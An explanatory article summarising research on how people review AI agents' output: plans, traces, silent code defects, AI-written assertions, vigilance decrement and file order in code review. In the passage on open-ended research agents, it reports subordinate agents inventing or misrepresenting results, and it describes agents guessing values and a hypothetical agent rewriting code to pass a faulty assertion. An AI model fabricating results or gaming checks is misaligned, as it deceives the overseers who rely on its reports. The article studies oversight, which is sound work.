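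More detailed planning leaves the agent fewer decisions to make, so this system may well prevent errors. But the plan still describes work that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the manager reads in the plan that the agent will match customers by name. She remembers the two Millers and tells it to use tax numbers instead. The agent revises the plan, and she approves it. Forty minutes later, the agent finds that a fifth of the rows in the second list have no tax number. It uses names for those rows and merges the two Millers into one customer. The manager already corrected this error in the plan, so she has a reason not to look for it. If the agent repeats the plan's wording in its summary, it will report that it matched customers by tax number, which is true of most of them.

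In the experiment by He and colleagues, the agent worked from a top-rated plan in 717 cases and still got the wrong result in 235 of them, about a third. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but gave it a wrong value, as if it had filtered the customer list by the contract's start date instead of its end date. In almost all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. The trip to Japan went wrong in a different way, because the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request even though the plan was correct. Participants who checked the actions as they came up could catch this, which is why their results for the trip were better. Current agents should fail less often, but the plan still can't show what the agent actually did.

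More recently, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology firm a web-browsing agent, Magentic-UI, whose plan users can edit before the run. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the participants noticed. A step such as "look up the ticket prices" would look sensible in a plan, and nobody could tell from it that one of the prices would be a guess.

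In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge answers the agent had already produced. Six justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One believed the answer because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." A sensible method makes a correct answer more likely, but the participant still needed to check whether the agent had found the right facts.

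### When the user's criteria change

Even an agent that follows the plan exactly can deliver something the user no longer wants. In the first Magentic-UI study, several participants changed their goals once they saw partial or complete results. Some added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, and others wanted a different format than they had asked for. When the main restaurant's website had technical problems, one participant asked for a table comparing several vendors instead.

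People often can't state a preference until they know what the options are. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, which the task description did not mention. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price, and one only the weekend prices. The participants had to make this choice themselves because there was no correct answer for the agent to guess, and they learned about the choice only from the run.

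The manager might open the merged list and find a customer who is in a legal dispute with her company. She had never thought about disputes, but she now knows that this customer shouldn't get a cheerful reminder. A more detailed plan would not necessarily have helped, because neither she nor the agent knew about the dispute when she approved the plan.

This makes a specification fixed in advance a less reliable standard for judging the result, because the work can meet every written requirement and still be wrong for its purpose. But if the manager adjusts her standard freely, she may lower it to fit what the agent produced. One participant in the Magentic-UI study got five of the six relevant tuna recipes, noticed that one was missing, and decided that five was "probably good enough". Five recipes are surely enough for a dinner, but if the agent were listing customers whose contracts are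 about to end, the manager would want to know that she was relaxing a requirement. She can only know that if she wrote the requirement down beforehand.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues distinguish between requirements and assumptions. Some requirements can go on a checklist before the run, such as that every customer on the list must have a contract ending in November. Assumptions are decisions that affect the result but are hard to foresee, such as what to do about a missing tax number. Asking about every small choice would overwhelm the user, so one of their designs listed the assumptions next to the finished answer. The manager can ask for such a list in her instruction, though she then depends on the agent to recognise and report its assumptions.

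She can also plan for changing her mind. Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues could not revise the plan once execution had begun, so anyone who noticed the missing currency exchange then could not add it. He and colleagues suggest letting the agent complete a simulated run first, so that users can see the outcome before deciding whether to revise the plan. The manager doesn't need a simulation for the customer lists. She can have the agent merge them without permission to send email, then read the result herself and write the email instruction as a separate task. By then she will know about the dispute and the missing tax numbers.

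## Reviewing the finished work and the record of how it was done

Once the agent has merged the lists, the manager can check what it did rather than what it planned to do. But reviewers often choose checks that give the same result whether or not something is wrong.

### Silent defects in code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. Six participants described themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. Each task called for a single function, such as one that adds up a customer's charges.

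The researchers controlled the quality of the agent's first attempt. In two of the six tasks, the code was correct. In another two, it had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, so the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants could submit their work only if it passed the checks. The researchers told them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee a correct solution. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

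The researchers had usable results for 71 silent-defect tasks. Participants resolved 28 of these, or 39 per cent.

The rate varied widely between defects. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them, and nine of 12 participants fixed it. In another, the function had to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged a class ending at ten with one starting at ten. Only one of 12 participants fixed that defect, a comparison that differed from the correct one by a single character. The 39 per cent is therefore an average over six defects, and six others could have given a very different figure.

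Dissanayake and colleagues used the activity logs to work out how far participants got with each defect. The experiment had two rounds of three tasks each, and the table shows both rounds.

| Stage reached | All 71 tasks | Round one (36) | Round two (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
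| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved it by this path | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Resolved it by any path | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Very few participants accepted the passing result without checking further. Reviews failed most often at the next stage, when participants chose an extra check. In 23 tasks the check was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, participants tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect.

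In the refund task, whether participants find the error depends on which check they choose. Testing a cancelled charge gives the right total, because the code handles cancellations correctly. The error appears when a participant enters a charge of 50 and a refund of 50, which should total zero but gives 50. This second test takes no more effort than the first, but the participant has to consider that refunds might go wrong.

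In five of the 35 tasks where participants had revealing evidence, they ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't see what the result meant and accepted the output. Writing down the expected answer before running the test would probably help, since a wrong number is easier to overlook when there is nothing to compare it with. In four more tasks, participants recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

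### Confidence, time and skill

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had failed to resolve a silent defect. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. A manager would therefore learn very little from asking employees whether they are sure their work is right.

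Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and these ratings were more informative. The average was 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. However, participants who generally gave high ratings did not check more than those who gave low ones. The ratings also came after the task, so participants who had found a defect already knew that their checking had worked.

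Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have helped them catch the defects they missed. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62 per cent) than when they missed it (43 per cent). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants may have been reading or thinking during these pauses. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished successful from unsuccessful reviews.

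People with more programming skill resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though the beginner and advanced figures are imprecise because those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people who regularly delegate work to agents had apparently not learned to review it better, at least for these defects.

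Participants improved from 28 per cent in round one to 51 per cent in round two, after seeing the results of their first three solutions. As the table shows, they made extra checks as often as before, but they chose more relevant ones and interpreted them better. Only the gains in recognising and resolving defects were statistically significant. One participant concluded from the first results that the tasks might contain a trap and checked more carefully afterwards. Telling reviewers what they have missed may therefore be useful, but every participant received this feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice.

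The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the tasks with correct code. This matters less than it would in a study where people only accept or reject, because participants had to repair the defect and couldn't raise their score by distrusting everything. They may still have wasted time on correct code or broken it.

### Attention after a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said it had "snapped me out of it" when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. In the experiment, the researchers could see how long such an effect lasts.

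Twelve participants met the silent defect right after the task with a visible failure, and they resolved 12 of 24 defects (50 per cent). Six participants had one task with correct code in between, and they resolved 1 of 11 (9 per cent). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check more carefully but that a single success can undo this. This explanation would fit older research on automation complacency. The difference remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but they call the finding suggestive because the second group had only six people.

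The comparison with the other 18 participants is another reason for caution. They met the silent defect before the visible failure in each round, and they resolved about 39 per cent of the silent defects. If the failure had sharpened people's attention for a while, the group of six should have fallen back to roughly that level, not to 9 per cent. The 18 aren't a perfect baseline, because they had also seen a visible failure by the second round. Still, most of the contrast comes from the very low 9 per cent figure, which could easily reflect the particular six people in that group.

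### What a passing test establishes

A test runs a program on a chosen input and passes if the output matches the expected one. A program that passes may still fail on other inputs or change something the test doesn't examine, and the expected output may be wrong. One participant in the experiment ran the tests and the required check and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

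How much a pass should reassure a reviewer depends on how likely faulty work was to fail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{faulty})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{faulty})}$$

Suppose 80 per cent of the agent's lists are correct, so the odds before the test are 4 to 1. If every correct list passes and half of the faulty ones fail, the last fraction is 2, and a pass raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. If every faulty list passes as well, the fraction is 1 and the manager learns nothing. The silent defects in the experiment were of this kind, because the researchers chose them to pass the supplied checks.

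Running more tests helps only slowly if nobody thinks about what they cover. If 1 per cent of the rows in a list are wrong, 20 rows picked at random will all be correct 82 per cent of the time ($0.99^{20}$). The manager would need to check about 300 rows to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. Even then, she would never find a customer who was missing from the list.

She could ask the agent to write the tests. This can save a lot of work, but the agent may repeat a misunderstanding in both the program and its tests. An agent that swaps day and month when it merges the lists may well do the same when it writes the expected answers. Several participants in the experiment had the agent generate tests or asked it to handle unusual cases. Another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated uppercase and lowercase letters alike, tried this, and found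 that the code failed. That participant had worked out what was still untested, which an agent's list of passed tests doesn't show by itself.

### Can people judge the tests an AI writes?

Some researchers have proposed that people review short checks written by the AI instead of reading all of its code. One such check is an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true and raises an error if it isn't. An assertion is much shorter than the program it checks, so it should be easier to review.

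In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. The study used 26 short functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion written by an AI model. Participants saw a function with one of its assertions, assumed the function was correct, and decided whether the assertion described it accurately.

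They recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones. If 49 per cent is the detection rate and the 26 per cent of correct assertions they rejected is the false-alarm rate, $d'$ is about 0.6. They could therefore tell the two apart only weakly, and they leaned towards acceptance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the worst case, the function took two lists and returned the elements they shared, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion kept repeats from the first list, so for the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it would pass only if the function returned two 1s instead of the correct single 1. Only 10 per cent of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct one accepted it. If an agent rewrote its code until such an assertion passed, it would turn a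 correct function into a faulty one.

Kaufman and Murali had expected plain-language explanations to help. They added comments of varying quality to some assertions, but even accurate comments brought no significant improvement over no comment. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were significantly less accurate than with an exact comment and significantly more confident than with no comment. A summary that leaves out a complication makes the work easier to understand but no easier to judge, so it could have the same effect on the manager.

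The study defined an incorrect assertion as one that rejects some correct results. Silent defects get through when an assertion is correct but too weak to catch them. Kaufman and Murali give the example of a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. Their sample assertion checks only the cases where the function returns true, so a function that always returned false would pass. Participants noticed this kind of weakness to some extent. They rated how completely each assertion captured the function, and among correct assertions, the ratings rose with the number of bugs the assertion could catch. But the correlation was only 0.18, too weak to rely on for any single assertion.

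Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted accuracy. Dissanayake and colleagues, by contrast, found that more skilled participants did better. Their participants also had to devise tests and repair code, which may reward skill more than judging a single line does. But their groups of beginners and experts were so small that the two results may not conflict.

Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. Eleven of the 50 judgements were wrong, including seven of the 12 that relied on intuition. Participants often worked through an example that would make the assertion fail, but usually only after they suspected a mistake. Looking for such an example would make more sense when an assertion seems right, because the reviewer is then about to accept it. One participant did this, saying "let me think if I can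 break this."

The assertions came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models would presumably write fewer wrong ones, but that wouldn't make people better at spotting those that remain. The functions were also short and self-contained, and Kaufman and Murali expect longer code to make the problem worse.

### Reading the trace

Only the record of the run showed that the agent had guessed the aquarium's youth price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three Magentic-UI studies, each with 12 participants, on how to present such records so that people find errors in them.

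In the first, participants ran several tasks at once and had the full trace, with text and screenshots. Besides the aquarium task, they asked the agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart and to collect tuna recipes from a website. One of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, and so were five of ten recipe lists. The participant with the wrong pizza order had added two side dishes and believed the log entry that all three items were in the cart, although the browser showed only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the relevant part of the page.

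Participants found the traces long and repetitive. Many focused on the final answer and opened the trace only if something looked odd. Some noticed a problem but did nothing about it. One saw that the agent was getting aquarium prices from an unofficial site, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter ways of presenting a run. Participants used them to judge finished answers and could still open the full trace.

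| Design | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A written justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

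Participants did best with the Specification on both right and wrong answers, so it didn't just make them more suspicious. But each design was tested on its own three tasks, so the Specification's may have been easier. It also took the longest. Participants complained that it broke up the context, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation. The Specification may have worked partly because it gave them a reason to look at the full trace.

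The third study tested an interface that combined the Specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it led to the relevant passage or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

With the new interface, participants judged 77 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 73 per cent with the plain trace, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the whole difference came from two fewer false alarms with the new one.

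Participants found errors faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, rating their confidence at an average of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the plain trace. Both estimates are rough because the study had only 12 people. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

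The green ticks in the checklist may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers added them by hand, ticking every requirement that the agent reported in its trace as met, even where the report was wrong. This is a fair imitation of a system that summarises an agent's own record. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Few people would do that for every answer at work.

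### Why a reasonable process makes a wrong answer convincing

Half of the participants in the second study trusted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Such trust is natural, since a colleague who describes a good method has usually done the work properly.

But a short description of the aquarium task reads the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up, so a reviewer who compares the description with what she would have done finds a match in both cases.

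A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right if most wrong answers come from one too. Suppose again that 80 per cent of the agent's answers are right, that all of these come from a reasonable-looking process, and that 90 per cent of the wrong ones do too. By Bayes' rule, seeing such a process raises the probability that the answer is right only from 80 to about 82 per cent. These numbers are invented, but as agents get better at choosing methods, a larger share of their remaining errors will come from reasonable-looking runs.

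A summary of the process still helps reviewers find errors in the method. One participant saw from the flow of decisions that the agent had never applied one of the criteria. The fruit-fly laboratory's team also caught its agent's mistake by examining the method. When the method is sound, the reviewer has to check individual steps for places where the agent could have lacked a fact it needed.

Participants in the third study often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A saving calculated from a guessed price can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. Seeing evidence also reassured people. One participant in the second study accepted a wrong answer because the screenshots contained the information the participant would have used.

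A trace also doesn't reliably show what the agent left out. One participant said they could check certain facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. Participants liked the Specification partly because it listed information the agent had failed to find.

### When the reviewers know the question better than the agent

The participants in these experiments judged work on tasks that someone else had given them, usually within minutes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead had researchers review work on questions from their own research. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the use of the model, and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written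 the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had made little progress on the questions.

One paper was about detecting when a certain type of prediction model is losing accuracy on new data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The conclusion would not follow even if every experiment were sound. The other paper was about personality traits in language models, and its reviewer, David Africa, criticised the agent for apparently hand-picking the traits it studied.

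These reviewers had spent months on the same questions. They knew which approaches were promising and what a good answer might look like, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's paper for a standard to judge it by. The review took days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Even so, the team first had to ask the agents to rewrite the papers because the original text was so hard to understand.

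The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the experts were better at deciding which ones mattered. The AI reviewers listed fatal objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking their approach. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, though an outside tool recommended accepting early drafts.

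Ordinary expert review is less dependable than this. Kirgis and colleagues cite two NeurIPS experiments in which separate committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Conference reviewers often have only a few hours and may not be specialists in the topic.

Other members of the team also read the agents' logs and found things that the papers did not reveal. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Subordinate agents had invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent had caught this each time. One agent had also stored an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository.

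The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. More importantly, both papers were poor, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate. The faults were also fairly conspicuous, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. The study therefore doesn't show whether these experts would have found a silent defect in an otherwise good paper. Newer models may write such papers, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of these models.

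The manager can't spend days on a customer list, but she can check it against a standard that doesn't come from the agent, which was these reviewers' main advantage. Besides counting the November contracts, she can write down a few customers who must appear on it, including one from the other firm whose contract ends in the first twelve days of the month.

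## How attention falls during a long review

Even a well-chosen check fails if the reviewer has stopped paying attention by the time she reaches the error. The manager may compare the first 20 customers with the original files row by row and only glance at the last 20. This can happen even if she doesn't trust the agent. How carefully she checks depends partly on how rarely the agent makes mistakes, but the length of the work and the time she has already spent on it have separate effects.

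### Two hours at Mackworth's clock

Research on these effects began in the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simplified version of the job, in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second. Observers had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped twice the usual distance. Each half-hour contained about 1,800 movements, of which 12 were double jumps at irregular intervals. Each session lasted two hours.

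In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that observers missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second, 27 per cent in the third and 28 per cent in the fourth. Most of the decline came between the first and second half-hours.

Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. It can begin much sooner than it did in Mackworth's clock test. When Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang (1983) showed people blurred digits in rapid succession, performance dropped within about five minutes. But Mackworth's observers still caught 72 per cent of the signals at the end of two hours.

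### Why detection falls

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that watching depletes mental resources because the observer must judge every movement of the pointer without a pause to recover. People rate such tasks as demanding and report more distress afterwards. Blood flow in the brain slows as detection falls, but it stays steady in people who look at the same display without having to detect anything. Detection also tends to fall more steeply when events come faster or when observers must compare each one with a remembered standard.

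Others think the task offers too little to do, so people get bored and their minds wander. When researchers interrupt people during a monotonous task and ask what they were thinking about, the share of unrelated thoughts tends to rise over time. In *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015), Thomson, Besner and Smilek propose that people have as many mental resources at the end of a task as at the start, but their control over those resources weakens, so more go to daydreaming.

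Neither view fits all the evidence. A busier display should be less boring, so simple boredom doesn't explain why faster events make the decline worse. Mackworth also found that observers' detection improved for a while after he telephoned them halfway through the watch and asked them to do even better. Depletion has trouble explaining this because the call gave them no rest, though it might have persuaded them to use effort they had been saving.

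A third possibility is that observers see the signals as well as ever but want to be surer before they report one. They start out expecting many double jumps, find very few, and become reluctant to press the key. In principle, comparing detections with false alarms should show whether this is right, because the sensitivity measure $d'$, which is calculated from both, falls only if perception gets worse.

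In practice there are often too few false alarms to tell. Thomson, Besner and Smilek make this objection in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (2016), and a calculation with Mackworth's detection rates shows how it works. Suppose that $d'$ was 4 throughout the watch, so the observers' perception never changed. The false-alarm rates that go with detection rates of 84 and 72 per cent are then

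$$F_{\text{first}}=\Phi(1.01-4)\approx 0.14\%, \qquad F_{\text{last}}=\Phi(0.58-4)\approx 0.03\%$$

where $\Phi$ turns a position on the bell curve back into a rate. In a test with 200 ordinary events per period, most observers would give no false alarms in either period. The formula for $d'$ doesn't work with a rate of zero, so researchers put in a small fixed number instead. That number is the same for both periods, so the whole fall in detection looks like a loss of 0.4 in $d'$.

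Researchers can get around this problem by varying how obvious the signals are. An observer who misses even a glaring signal has probably stopped attending, because slightly worse perception or a slightly stricter criterion would not cause such a miss. McCarley and Yamani used this approach in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021) and concluded that lapses of attention, poorer perception and a stricter criterion all contribute.

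The best way to organise the work depends on why attention falls. If watching depletes people, they need shorter sessions with rest in between, and an easier task should help. If their minds wander, a different activity may do as much good as a rest, and an easier task could make things worse. These changes would do little for a reviewer who has become too reluctant to report errors. She needs to know how common errors are and how serious it is to miss one.

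### How reading differs from watching

Mackworth's clock experiment doesn't show that a manager can read a customer list for half an hour before her attention declines, because the two tasks differ. His observers knew exactly what a signal looked like, but the pointer set the pace, and they saw each double jump only for a moment and couldn't look again. The manager can slow down, go back or take a break, and the error will still be in the list. But she doesn't know what the error will look like, and she may have to compare two files and think about dates before she can recognise it.

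The clock test is more like watching several agents' traces scroll past, which start-and-end review doesn't involve. Someone reading finished work may lose concentration in other ways, such as by skimming or deciding that she has read enough. Studies of code review are a better guide to these lapses, because code reviewers also read at their own pace.

### Bugs in the first and last files

Programmers usually review each other's changes before adding them to the shared code. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a proposed change is called a pull request, and its files are listed alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, of which 26,685 had at least one comment from a human reviewer. In pull requests with two to ten files, the first files received the most comments, and the number fell towards the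 end of the list.

This was still true after Fregnan and colleagues accounted for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting, and whether a file contained tests, which tend to get fewer comments. The correlation between position and comments was modest, about −0.20. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) puts the decline at around 16 per cent per file. At that rate, the fifth file would get about half as many comments as the first. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and Kalina, 2023) found that earlier files also get more comments in IntelliJ IDEA, a large commercial software project.

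Reviewers may leave fewer comments for reasons other than less careful reading. A reviewer who sees the same mistake in several files may mention it only once, although a manual check of 100 pull requests found such comments in only eight. Alphabetical order may also put different kinds of files at the top and bottom.

Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that controlled the order. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a code change of five short files as they normally would, without telling them that it contained two planted bugs. One bug was in a function that set customer discounts. The documentation specified 10 per cent off for membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. The other was in a function that calculated shipping costs. It lacked a "break", the statement that ends one case in a list of cases, so it added both the UK surcharge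 and the surcharge for all other countries to parcels going to the UK.

For about half of the participants, the discount file came first and the shipping file last. The others saw them the other way round.

| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

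The odds of finding a bug are the number of people who found it divided by the number who missed it. For the discount bug, the odds were 34 to 22 when it was in the first file and 18 to 32 when it was in the last, a drop of 64 per cent. The share of people who found it fell by about 40 per cent, from 61 per cent to 36 per cent. The two measures are easy to confuse, and later work has misquoted the result as a bug in the first file being "64% more likely" to be found.

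The difference for the missing break was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Each participant had one bug in the first file and one in the last. Comparing each person's results on the two, 34 people found only the bug in the first file and 16 found only the one in the last.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that detection of the discount bug fell more because the bug takes more effort to find. A reviewer has to read the documentation, work out what the code does and notice that the two disagree. One participant who missed it said that "there was not anything obviously wrong with the code". A missing break is a familiar pattern, and a programmer can spot it without understanding what the function is for. The study had only one bug of each kind, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, reviewers of agents' work are also more likely to miss silent defects, such as the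 swapped dates, as their attention falls, because finding them takes the same kind of comparison.

The files had only 44 to 63 lines each, so the fall didn't require a two-hour watch. Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. By the last file they may have been tired, had too much to keep in mind, or felt they had done enough. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes. More than 70 per cent of participants believed a file's position had made no difference to whether they found each bug, so reviewers probably won't correct for the effect unless someone tells them about it.

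### The middle and end of a long change

Fregnan and colleagues planted no bugs in the second, third or fourth file, so their experiment did not test detection in the middle of a change. The comments suggest that attention declines gradually rather than dropping suddenly at the end, but they measure reviewers' activity, not whether they find bugs. When an agent changes 40 files, a reviewer who reads from the top should therefore assume that the last files are at some risk and that the middle is probably covered less well than the beginning, though nobody knows how much coverage declines over that many files.

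The order of the files can also arise by accident. The researchers moved a bug from the first file to the last just by renaming the files. An agent that creates new files usually picks their names, and so affects which ones the reviewer sees first. In one study, though, 44.6 per cent of reviewers departed from alphabetical order. In the survey *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), only 10.2 per cent of reviewers thought alphabetical order was optimal.

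Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the consequences in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. For files that were later changed again, they checked whether the next change was a bug fix. It was for 56.7 per cent of files in first position and 61.5 per cent of files in thirtieth position. This difference is tiny, though with so much data it is still statistically significant.

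The measure is also crude, because Rahman and colleagues counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "fix", "error" or "fail", which is why more than half of the files qualified. Only a very large change has a thirtieth file, so the effects of position and size are hard to separate. Changes of around ten files had the fewest later fixes, while those with two or three files and those with 20 or more had many. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context, in which case cutting an agent's work into the smallest possible pieces would not make it safer. But small changes may also just be more common in code that people fix often.

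There is clearer evidence that comments become sparser in large changes. With each additional file in a change, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by 8.7 per cent. With 25 additional files, the odds would be about a tenth as high. A reviewer may have read the files without comments and found nothing to say, so her colleagues can't tell from a lack of comments whether anyone looked.

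A lively discussion under a change isn't proof that the reviewers found everything either. Files that later needed a fix had 17 per cent higher odds of having received a comment. This doesn't mean the comments were useless, because a complicated file will attract both comments and bugs.

### The work of checking

A long review also tires people because checking takes effort. Fan, Liu and colleagues studied this in *When Help Hurts* (CHI 2026), an experiment in which 60 participants solved three Python tasks. They worked without AI or with one of three assistants. One completed code as they typed, another answered questions in a chat, and the third asked for structured instructions. All three used the same AI model, so differences between them came from the way people worked with it.

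The assistants reduced participants' workload and made them faster and more accurate, but they also created new work, since participants had to check and repair the output. Fan and colleagues built an index of this "verification load" from failed attempts, the time until the code first ran, rewriting, pauses, and switches between windows. Stress and fatigue rose over the tasks, and the index statistically accounted for part of the rise.

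An assistant can therefore save effort overall and still leave its user more tired from checking. But people also pause, fail and rewrite when a task is hard, so the index may partly measure difficulty rather than verification. The experiment mostly took place in a single session, with a small follow-up the next day, so it can't show how tired people get after weeks of checking an agent's output.

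People may also fail to notice how hard they are working. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read six pieces of Java code, each about 30 to 70 lines long. For three of them, the students could ask the AI chatbot Gemini for help. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the students had to press a button each time. This test is common in research on distracted driving, and slower reactions indicate that the main task is taking up more mental capacity.

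The students' reactions were 11.2 per cent slower with AI than without, but they did not rate the tasks with AI as significantly more demanding or difficult. Their reactions were still 6.9 per cent slower during the quiz after each piece of code if they had used the chatbot, although it was no longer available. Quiz scores were almost the same, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without.

White and colleagues think that the students had to manage the chatbot and compare its explanation with their own, in addition to understanding the code. Fan and colleagues may have found a lower workload because their participants had to write code, and the assistant took over some of the writing. The students only had to read, so the chatbot mainly gave them more text. The manager is in a similar position when she reads a list together with the agent's summary of it.

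The result does not yet show that AI help wears reviewers out. The code was easy, so scores clustered near the top and left little room for the AI to improve them. Part of the extra load may have come from using a chatbot on a second screen. Slower reactions can also mean that people are thinking harder, as reviewers should. Each reading lasted at most six minutes and was followed by a quiz, a questionnaire and a minute's rest, so the experiment measured load at a given moment, not fatigue over an afternoon.

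There is less evidence on what happens over a working day. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began to promote AI tools. They found that work had become more mentally intense, partly because developers had to understand code they hadn't written well enough to take responsibility for it. Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, argues that when a request is vague, the effort of checking grows faster than the output. That sounds plausible, but the column is based on eight sources, seven of them blog posts and similar accounts by practitioners.

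### When the amount of work doubles

Agents also increase the number of pieces of work to review, but people don't necessarily review more in response. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time and found that the balance of their work had shifted from creating code to verifying it. It did not find that they reviewed more code.

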